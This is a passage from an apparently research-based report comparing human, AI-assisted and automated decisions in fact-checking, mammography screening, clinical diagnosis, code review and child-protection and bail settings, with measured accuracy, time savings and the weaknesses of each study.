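If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when x is below 0.5. Its accuracy is then the larger of x and 1 − x.

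| AI's probability that the statement is true (x) | Person who sees it, V(x) | AI alone, max(x, 1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% |
| 0.50 | 62% | 50% |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% |

At x = 0.5, automated decisions would be right half the time. People were right 62% of the time, so their own knowledge and searches added 12 percentage points. At x = 0.81, always answering "true" would give the right answer 81% of the time, but people who saw that number and had a search engine were right only 79% of the time.

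The two columns are equal at about x = 0.33 and x = 0.69, so the best policy is to let the AI decide outside this range and people decide within it.

Whether people should see the AI's probability on the cases they receive depends on the shape of V. Suppose half the cases have x = 0.4 and half have x = 0.6. The designer could show people these numbers, or tell them only that the average is 0.5. If V is convex (bends upwards like a bowl), people do at least as well on average with the exact numbers. The estimated curve was roughly convex, so showing the exact probability is best. But the curve was also nearly flat between 0.33 and 0.69, so Agarwal and colleagues predicted that showing the exact probability would add only 0.3 points.

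These predictions assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are given, so that how the designer chose the cases or worded the advice makes no further difference. If this assumption is right, a single experiment is enough to predict the results of arrangements nobody has tried.

### Five arrangements compared

The second stage, in September 2024, tested the predictions with 2,000 new participants. Each participant judged eight statements under each of five arrangements, in random order.

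| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with the AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide every case with the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide every case with one of three AI ratings (low, middle, high) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
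| People decide every case alone | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Full automation would score 73.3%. This figure and the AI's share of the results in the top two rows come from the AI's calibrated probabilities, because no participant needed to judge the automated statements.

AI assistance on every case raised people's accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, but the AI alone would have done slightly better. This is augmentation without complementarity, as in most of the pooled experiments. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest after seeing its probability, accuracy reached 74.9%, which is complementarity. Very little of the gain came from people and the AI working on the same statement. When people decided the uncertain cases without seeing the AI's probability, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The earlier work with radiologists had a similar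 result.

Sorting also more than halved the time people spent on the task. They averaged 45 seconds per statement when they had assistance on every case, and 20 seconds across all statements when the AI decided the ones it had high confidence in.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best possible way of combining the AI's probabilities with those of assisted participants would have been 75.3% accurate, only slightly better than the 74.9% that sorting achieved. This maximum depends on how much the participants had found out. They were members of the public who spent less than a minute on a statement, and they didn't add much. Without the AI but with a search engine, they scored only 3 or 4 points above the roughly 65% that always answering "true" would have achieved. Professional fact-checkers would presumably beat the AI over a wider range of probabilities, so it would be best to give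 them more of the cases.

The predictions were all within 1.6 points of the results, which is good for arrangements that nobody had tested before. The largest error was for people working alone, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also a little easier for people. The assumption behind V doesn't allow for this.

Unlike learning to defer and CoDoC, the approach does account for how people may adjust to the cases they receive. Suppose the AI automatically accepts every statement with a probability above 0.58 of being true, and people judge the rest. Most of the true statements are gone, so a sensible person becomes more willing to answer "false". Based on answers people gave before any sorting, they would be expected to get 61.2% of these statements right, while Agarwal and colleagues' method predicts 65.3%. They didn't test this arrangement,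 but the gap suggests that estimates from historical records could be off by several percentage points. The adjustment also requires people to know how the cases were sorted.

### Overconfidence and reduced effort

Participants did worse than a confident AI because they trusted their own evidence too much. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called certainly false and 16% of those they called certainly true. They saw the correct answer after every statement, but a few dozen rounds of feedback evidently weren't enough to correct their overconfidence.

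Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how much accuracy would have improved if participants had avoided one or both mistakes. Giving their own evidence its proper weight would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, giving the AI's probability its proper weight would have raised it by 0.1, and doing both would have raised it by 2.2. Telling these participants that the AI was better than they thought would therefore have helped little, because they already judged it about right.

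The radiologists who read chest X-rays seem to have had the opposite problem, giving the AI's evidence far too little weight and their own about the right amount. In the same kind of model, where the ideal weight is 1, the fact-checkers gave the AI 0.8 and themselves 1.6. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own ability but distrust outside advice, while amateurs trust the advice but misjudge their own ability. This is only a guess, because there was just one experiment on each group and the tasks were very different. The researchers also hadn't planned this part of the analysis.

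Exaggerating the AI's confidence, for example by showing 100% when the AI is only 75% sure, would help with this problem only while people took the numbers at face value. During that time, accuracy would rise to an estimated 74.7%, almost as high as with sorting. People who get feedback would eventually learn that "100%" is exaggerated, and accuracy would settle at about 73.3%. That is slightly lower than when people see the AI's actual probabilities, because the exaggeration hides real differences between cases.

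People also worked less when the AI was confident. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. The second stage allows a cleaner comparison, between people who saw the AI's probability and people who didn't.

| AI's probability | Change in time per statement | Change in use of outside sources |
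|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | −4.4 seconds | −7 points |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | −1.0 second | −3 points |
| Above 0.75 | −7.0 seconds | −11 points |

The reduction in effort lowered accuracy surprisingly little. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often participants would have been right from their own evidence alone. Seeing the AI's probability lowered this rate by 2.7 percentage points for statements the AI rated as probably false, and by almost nothing for the others. Some of the reduction in effort is also reasonable, because a search is less likely to change the answer when the AI's confidence is 95% than when it is 50%.

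The effect matters more if people are there to catch the AI's confident errors, since they check those cases least. It may also be larger in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which a more precise AI reduced recruiters' effort by nearly 40% and led to worse decisions overall. If V reflected such behaviour, it could be better to give people vaguer advice.

### Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol

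GPT-4o was a leading model at the time of the experiment, but AI has improved a great deal since. Agarwal and colleagues therefore estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. They had it assess 5,000 of the statements, calibrated its probabilities, and combined them with the V curve from 2024.

| AI | AI decides everything | People decide everything with the AI's probability | Best division of cases | Share that goes to people |
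|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With Sol, the stronger AI, the best policy still gives people about one statement in seven, but the gain over full automation falls from 2.3 points to 0.4 (calculated before rounding). Sol's probabilities are rarely close to 0.5. Most of the statements the policy gives people have probabilities near 0.33 or 0.69, where people and Sol are about equally accurate, so handing them over barely changes overall accuracy.

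With GPT-4o, the usual arrangement of having people decide every case with the AI's help was about as good as full automation. With Sol and web search, it would score more than three points lower than full automation, because people would keep overruling a model whose judgment is nearly always better than theirs.

No one has tested Sol with human participants, so these figures depend on V staying the same when the AI changes, which is doubtful. The participants could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't, so they had information the AI lacked, as did the people who saw a photograph of the house when estimating its price. Sol has already searched, so the statements it is still unsure about may be ones that a search can't settle. People might then get far fewer than 62% of them right, and even the estimated gain of 0.4 points would be too high.

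The ground-truth labels are another weak point. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database and found that in 12, the database's label was wrong or the statement was ambiguous. If that share held for all the disagreements, Sol's real error rate would be about 5%, not 14%. A sample of 20 is too small to rely on, but it suggests that some of the "uncertain" cases have no clear answer for a person to find.

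The estimate is also weak evidence about other kinds of work. The experiment used politically neutral statements about published facts, which suit a model trained on most of the web, and it counted every error equally. In medicine, a doctor who can examine the patient has information that a better model won't necessarily have, and missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm. The method still applies to other work, so an organisation that has estimated V for its own staff can work out how a new model would change the best division of cases, although it would be wise to check the answer with a small trial.

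### When advice is better than automation

The fact-checking experiment found almost no use for advice once the AI had taken the confident cases. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, offer a simple model of when advice does help. It depends on how good the AI is compared with the person, and on how well the person tells right advice from wrong. Let *r* be the chance that a person who would have been wrong accepts right advice, and *w* the chance that a person who would have been right accepts wrong advice. Then, if the two make their errors independently:

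- Automation beats advice if (AI's odds of being right ÷ person's odds) is greater than (1 − *w*) ÷ (1 − *r*).
- Advice beats the person alone if the same ratio is greater than *w* ÷ *r*.

Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time and accepts 60% of an AI's right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. She should work alone if the AI is right less than 67% of the time, and the AI should decide alone if it is right more than 82% of the time. Giving her advice is best only in between. If she were a better judge of advice, accepting 80% of what is right and 20% of what is wrong, advice would be best when the AI is right between 43% and 92% of the time. As AI gets more accurate, advice can remain the best choice only if people get better at judging it.

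Fügener and colleagues applied the model to an earlier experiment in which 458 online workers sorted 100 pictures into ten classes, such as breeds of dog. Some worked alone, and others had advice from an AI that classified 77 of the pictures correctly. The researchers then simulated different ways of dividing the work and compared each with having one person sort each picture without advice. Automating everything raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, giving advice on everything raised it by 11.7, and the best mixture raised it by 19.5.

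In that mixture, the AI decided the 64 pictures it was most sure of. One person with advice decided each of the next 16, and four or five people worked on each of the remaining 20. The total number of human answers was the same as with one person per picture, so sorting helped partly by letting people spend more effort on the hardest cases. The advice did not help overall (−0.4 points), but it added 6.1 points in a version of the simulation limited to people who were good at telling right advice from wrong. It also added 7.2 points in a version where people and the AI struggled with the same pictures, because sorting could then achieve little.

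This is a simulation that recombines old answers, and nobody worked under the mixed arrangement. But it points to a gain that is missing from the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is based on one person spending under a minute on each uncertain statement. A fact-checking organisation that had automated 86% of its checks could have several people examine each remaining statement, or have one person spend much longer on it.

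## Field trials in hospitals and workplaces

The participants in the fact-checking experiment had little to lose from a wrong answer. Field trials test AI with staff doing their ordinary work, where a mistake can harm a patient or break a product. Researchers can also follow patients afterwards to see whether their health improves, since an AI can make decisions more accurate or save time without making patients healthier. But hospitals rarely let an AI decide alone, so most field trials can test for augmentation but not complementarity.

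### MASAI: one radiologist or two

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although more than 99% of the women screened have no breast cancer. In Sweden, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI could pick out the scans that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual double reading.

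*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial in which a commercial system called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. On scans that scored 8 or above, the system could also mark suspicious spots, but radiologists saw the marks only after first looking at the scan without them. A radiologist always decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, and could discuss a difficult scan with a colleague at a meeting. Sixteen radiologists read the scans, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read.

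Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the risk score before the scan because they wanted it to influence their reading. They expected radiologists to miss less on scans they knew were high-risk and to raise fewer false alarms on the rest, although seeing the score first might also invite the over-reliance that laboratory experiments have found.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reported those that appeared later.

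| | AI-supported reading | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. They recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so the number of false alarms hardly changed.

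Nobody measured how much time this saved. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour. At that rate, 48,444 fewer readings would save about 970 hours. The true figure could be lower if radiologists read more slowly when nobody else will check the scan.

An earlier analysis of the first 39,996 women in the AI group shows how well the AI sorted the scans:

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
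|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The radiologists contributed a lot too. They recalled only 416 of the 2,875 women with a score of 10, and half of those 416 had cancer. For the roughly 1% of scans with the highest risk, they were told to recall the woman unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm. They still recalled only 189 of these 490 women, and 136 of those 189 had cancer.

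So an AI that recalled everyone with a score of 10 would have raised far more false alarms than the radiologists did. But it could have used a stricter threshold, and the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone. MASAI therefore shows that radiologists did better with the AI than without it, but not whether they did better than the AI would have alone. It also can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effects of showing the scores and marks, because the AI group had all three.

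### Cancers between screenings

The main worry about single reading was that one radiologist would miss cancers that two would have caught. A missed cancer may become an interval cancer, one diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screening is due. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive, so their number is a closer measure of patient outcomes than the number of cancers found at screening.

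The AI group had 12% fewer of them, but the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, given the savings in work. The result narrowly meets that standard, so it is good evidence that AI-supported reading isn't much worse than double reading, but weak evidence that it is better. The headline of Lund University's press release about the trial, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, includes the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases". That is true of the counts, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

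Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other. This difference was statistically significant, but it needs care because of how they calculated it:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Measured sensitivity was 338 ÷ 420 in the AI group and 262 ÷ 355 in the other group. The AI group therefore had 65 more cancers in total, though random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of women with the disease. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the extra cancers. Some were probably ones that double reading would have found at the next screening, and others may never have caused symptoms. Both kinds raise measured sensitivity, but finding a cancer one screening earlier may help a woman, while finding one that would never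 have caused symptoms exposes her to treatment she didn't need.

Doctors worry most about unnecessary treatment with in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue. The AI group had 68 of these and the other group 45. About half the increase was in the high-grade form and none in the lowest grade, which is somewhat reassuring. The next round of screening would be more informative, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if the AI brought diagnoses forward. None of the three MASAI analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

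All the reading took place at one Swedish clinic, with one AI product and one make of mammography machine. Most of the radiologists had more than five years of experience, and only those with more than two years could read scans alone. A clinic with less experienced staff might lose more by dropping the second reader.

### PRAIM: radiologists who chose when to use the AI

The German study PRAIM was more than four times as large and covered 12 screening sites, but its design was weaker. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report on 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Two radiologists still read every scan. The AI helped in two ways:

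- It tagged 57% of scans as "normal" in the radiologist's list of work.
- If a radiologist passed a scan that the AI considered highly suspicious, it showed an alert, pointed to the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to reconsider.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. Recall rates were about the same.

The adjustment was necessary because the study did not assign women to groups at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI's viewing software for each scan, and they could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some read the tagged scans with the AI software and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the old software had a better zoom and worked better in meetings with colleagues. As a result, the comparison group had a disproportionate share of suspicious scans. The researchers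 learned of this during the study and had to change their analysis.

They adjusted for which radiologists had read a scan and whether it had a "normal" tag, and gave most weight to cases where the choice of software could have gone either way. This changed the results a great deal:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
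| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Before adjustment, the AI group's recall rate was 16% higher, and afterwards it was 2.5% lower. The adjustment may well be right. When Eisemann and colleagues applied the same method to a sham intervention, they found almost no effect (0.8%), as they should have. But the 95% interval runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so some bias could remain. A randomised trial such as MASAI doesn't depend on such a correction. Staff at Vara, the company that makes the AI, also co-wrote the study.

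Most of the additional cancers in PRAIM were in situ. The rate of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could be due to chance. In MASAI, the increase in invasive cancers was clear (270 against 217). PRAIM had also not yet followed women long enough to count interval cancers, so it provides even less evidence about whether patients benefited.

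The study gives an unusually detailed record of how radiologists responded to the AI. They saw 2,233 alerts about scans they had just judged normal, changed their minds 1,077 times and found 204 cancers as a result. The second radiologist might have caught some of these anyway. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer, and therefore how often the radiologists were right to overrule the AI.

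On average, radiologists spent 39 seconds on a scan tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on any other. The difference doesn't measure time saved, since normal scans may be quicker to read anyway and the researchers couldn't time the comparison group. They also calculated that if nobody read the tagged scans, readings would fall by 57%, but 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group, all of which radiologists had found in those scans, would have been missed. No one has tried this form of selective automation in this programme.

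### Diagnostic software that saved time

In 2026 Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues published ALLIANCE, a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have certified for medical use. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians at seven institutions in Germany and Norway diagnosed three cases of rare rheumatic disease. These were written cases from published reports, so the trial is closer to the laboratory experiments than to MASAI, although it tested a product that hospitals can buy.

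The physicians gave a diagnosis unaided, then consulted either Prof. Valmed or other resources. The comparison group could use anything except language models, according to the trial's registration, which Syfrah reproduces. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the accuracy before and after these consultations.

| | With Prof. Valmed | With other resources |
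|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, unaided | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct diagnosis, afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among the top three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The software, Prof. Valmed, raised physicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points compared with no help. It made them faster than the resources they already use did, but no more accurate. Prof. Valmed alone was right 33.3% of the time, the same rate as physicians using it, so there was no complementarity.

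Halving the time would be useful if accuracy did not fall, but the trial, with three cases and 82 physicians, was too small to establish that. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a 95% interval for the difference in accuracy from about 14 points worse to 10 points better. After the physicians consulted the software, their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose only from 22% to 33%.

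A trial by some of the same researchers had nearly the opposite result. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. They were also much slower, at 505 seconds per case against 287. Perhaps the students spent the time testing the model's suggestions while the physicians in ALLIANCE mostly accepted them, but the two trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

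### Emergency doctors who stopped opening the tool

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* reports a pilot of SHAKED, a tool built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. According to its published summary, the tool was integrated safely, but its use declined steadily over four weeks. Yesil (2026) reports in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* that the study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no harm to patients.

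Doctors' rate of use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for half of her patients at the start of a shift would open it for about a fifth four hours later.

Patients in both units spent an average of 4.9 hours in the department. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with the tool, but this could be due to chance. Nobody opened the tool for many of the patients, so the averages may hide a benefit for the others. The reviewers' ratings don't show that the tool made decisions more accurate, because an output can be clinically appropriate without telling the doctor anything new.

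Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, though hours on shift are only a rough measure of it. Doctors may also have fewer new patients to assess towards the end of a shift. Fatigue within shifts doesn't obviously explain the decline over four weeks, which might reflect fading novelty or doctors learning when the tool was worth using. The odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. If doctors were skipping it mainly in simple cases, some of the decline was sensible.

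Laboratory experiments on under-reliance will miss this problem if they put the advice on the screen every time.

### Colonoscopy after months with AI

When an AI works well and doctors use it, a hospital may instead worry that its doctors will become worse at working without it. Bainbridge expected skills to fade in this way, and the best-known test has been in colonoscopy.

During a colonoscopy, an AI can mark possible growths on the live video for the doctor to examine. Doctors judge the quality of the procedure by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma (a benign growth that can become cancer). *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two randomised trials in which AI raised this rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% among 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% among 1,058. In the first trial, the gain came mainly from small adenomas. Neither trial measured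 whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it at the end of 2021. After the introduction, the centres used AI for some colonoscopies but not others, depending on the date. In colonoscopies without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 95% interval for the drop is about 2 to 10 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

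A before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the drop. The study had no centres that went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused it. The patients in the two periods were different, and the second group may have had fewer adenomas. The centres were also busier in the second period, when they performed about 1,380 colonoscopies, including those with AI, so doctors may have been more rushed.

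Even if the AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors used to AI help might search less carefully without it, but could still search as well as ever if they tried. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose an ability but long enough to change a habit. The difference matters because a reminder might fix a habit, while lost skill would take practice to rebuild. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months and then test all of them without it.

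*Augmentation or erosion?*, whose searches ran to August 2026, cites no replication of the finding. The review labels it a "signal", a term used there for results from single studies or from designs open to other explanations. The review is selective, so it may omit an existing replication.

### Code review at a software company

Software companies also must decide how many people should check each piece of work. A programmer submits a proposed change, known as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data cover 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

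Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The rollout wasn't random, so the researchers compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with colleagues' output in the same months. They attribute a rise of about 50% to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, in early 2026, and the researchers can't tell how much of it was due to AI.

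By the end, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's own labels. The total number of pull requests had tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only 50%.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled, and 21% of the new total is more than 39% of the old one, so reviewers didn't slack off. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

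The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reasonable evidence that the company didn't have a sudden increase in faults bad enough for someone to notice them and undo the change.

A steady revert rate is poor evidence that the lighter review was good enough. Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change instead of patching it. Suppose that every 100 changes contain 10 faults, and that developers notice and revert two. If lighter review let through 20 faults, and people who knew the code less well noticed and reverted only one in ten, the revert rate would still be 2%. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain may not show up for years. He and colleagues point out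 that their measures miss such problems, and that growth in the total number of changes lowers the share that are reverts.

The flat revert rate also has several possible explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, the AI may have written better code, or human review may never have prevented many reverts. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, which revert rates don't measure.

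This company may be an extreme case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools, but others show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 64% fewer comments per line on AI-assisted pull requests than on pull requests in early 2024, before such tools were in use. On pull requests with no trace of AI, they wrote 54% fewer. People also reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests, typically by about eight percentage points.

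### When people see the output and what they can overrule

The trials differ in how the AI's output reaches people and in how much happens without their agreement.

| Study | When people see the AI's output | What the AI settles by itself |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Score before reading, marks after a first look | Whether a scan gets a second reader |
| PRAIM | "Normal" tag before reading, alert after passing a suspicious scan | Nothing |
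| ALLIANCE | After an unaided diagnosis | Nothing |
| Emergency department | Only if they open the tool | Nothing |
| Colonoscopy | During the procedure | Nothing |
| Software company | During review | Late in the study, approval of some changes |

MASAI's large saving in readings didn't depend on whether radiologists trusted the AI, because scans that scored below 10 got only one reading unless the first reader asked for help. The emergency tool had no effect unless a busy doctor chose to open it. PRAIM's radiologists could also choose, and many used the AI mostly for scans where it was likely to save them effort. An AI that changes who does the work is therefore more likely to save time than one that provides advice, although mammography is also narrower and more repetitive than emergency medicine.

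In the hospital studies, a person could overrule the AI on every patient, but that power helps less if people stop using it. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead radiologists to over-rely on the AI over time. In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study, radiologists did reject fewer of the AI's findings in the second year. At the software company, developers could question any change, but about a third of the changes went unreviewed.

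The best time to show radiologists the AI's output is unclear. Radiologists using AI found more cancers both in MASAI, where they saw the score first, and in PRAIM, where the alert came after they had decided. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD kept the AI's results from radiologists while they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a scan above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if both radiologists had passed it. Eisemann and colleagues report that in ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with 4% fewer recalls. No trial has randomly assigned radiologists to see the same AI's output at different times.

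A trial at 30 sites in England will test whether software can replace the second human reader of mammograms, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. Replacing the second reader would be a more drastic change than the one tested in MASAI, where two radiologists still read the scans that the AI rated highest risk. Those scans contained 85% of the cancers found in the first 39,996 women.

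## Faulty data, human overrides and legal duties in courts and child protection

The mammography trials could follow women after a normal result and count the cancers that radiologists had missed. Courts and public agencies rarely have such a check. Researchers who compare people with AI there usually depend on administrative records, and three faults in those records can mislead them:

- The AI may have received wrong inputs.
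- The recorded outcome may be a poor stand-in for the real aim of the decision.
- The outcome may be known only for some cases, because the decision itself determined what anyone could observe.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

Call workers at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect a social worker should investigate. The hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Since August 2016, workers have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from county records on the family. If the score for the risk that officials will remove the child from home is 18 or more, the tool marks the case for "mandatory" investigation. Workers need a supervisor's approval to override this.

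Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some scores were wrong because database queries had mistakenly returned zeros. As a result, the model could score a family with a long record as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 referrals to recalculate the correct scores and compare them with the scores workers had seen.

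| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" flag, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" flag, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15, should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, all other cases | About 30% |

Workers followed wrong scores less often than correct ones. They were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When scores were too high, workers were clearly less likely to follow them only at the top of the scale. Their extra investigations also seem well chosen, because among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency later provided services to more than half of those whose score was too low and to 15% of the others.

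The workers did much better than the physicians in the heart-sound experiment, of whom few noticed that their AI was failing. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. The workers heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, which still held the correct values. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the tool gave them only a number, without an explanation that might have discouraged them from looking further. The researchers couldn't test these reasons, and workers hired since the launch might do worse, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

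The study also makes it hard to tell how much workers over-relied on the tool. They still investigated 57% of the families it had flagged by mistake, but they investigated about 45% of all calls, and many of the wrongly flagged families probably had fairly high scores anyway. The "correct" score is only what the model would have produced with the right inputs, so it isn't ground truth about the child.

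Wrong inputs can bias a comparison in either direction. Testing the county's model on old records with the right values would have overestimated how well it would work on live calls, while comparing it with workers during the fault would have underestimated it. The workers might also have done less well with a different fault. If the records they looked up had contained the same zeros, they would have had only the call to rely on.

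The tool influenced decisions. Among cases whose correct score called for mandatory investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. The share of investigations that led to new services rose from 18% to 21%, though a before-and-after comparison can't establish that the tool caused the increase.

### When the recorded outcome isn't the aim

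The best-known example of a poor stand-in comes from health care. Many American health systems use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that predicted patients' future health costs. Costs are easy to measure and tend to be higher for sick people. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

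The algorithm therefore scored Black patients too low for their needs. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A check of the algorithm's accuracy at predicting costs would have found little wrong, because its predictions were about equally good for both groups. Suppose a nurse picks a very sick patient with low bills, and the algorithm picks a healthier one with high bills. Researchers who use costs as the ground truth will count the nurse's choice as an error and the algorithm's as a success. A poor stand-in for the real aim tends to favour the AI, because the AI learned to predict the stand-in while the person was pursuing the real aim.

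The Allegheny model has a similar weakness. It predicts whether officials will remove a child from home, which isn't a direct measure of harm. A child whose suffering at home goes undiscovered would count as low-risk, while an unnecessary removal would seem to confirm a high score. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that call workers have to consider more than risk, so a worker who departs from the score hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Bail research has to use arrests as a stand-in for crime, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol.

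### When only released defendants can miss court

In many American courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge tries to predict whether the defendant would miss court or commit a crime if released. Nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge rules on 100 defendants and releases 70 of them. An algorithm would also release 70, but not exactly the same ones.

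| Judge | Algorithm | Defendants | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 60 | 8 |
| Release | Jail | 10 | 6 |
| Jail | Release | 10 | Unknown |
| Jail | Jail | 20 | Unknown |

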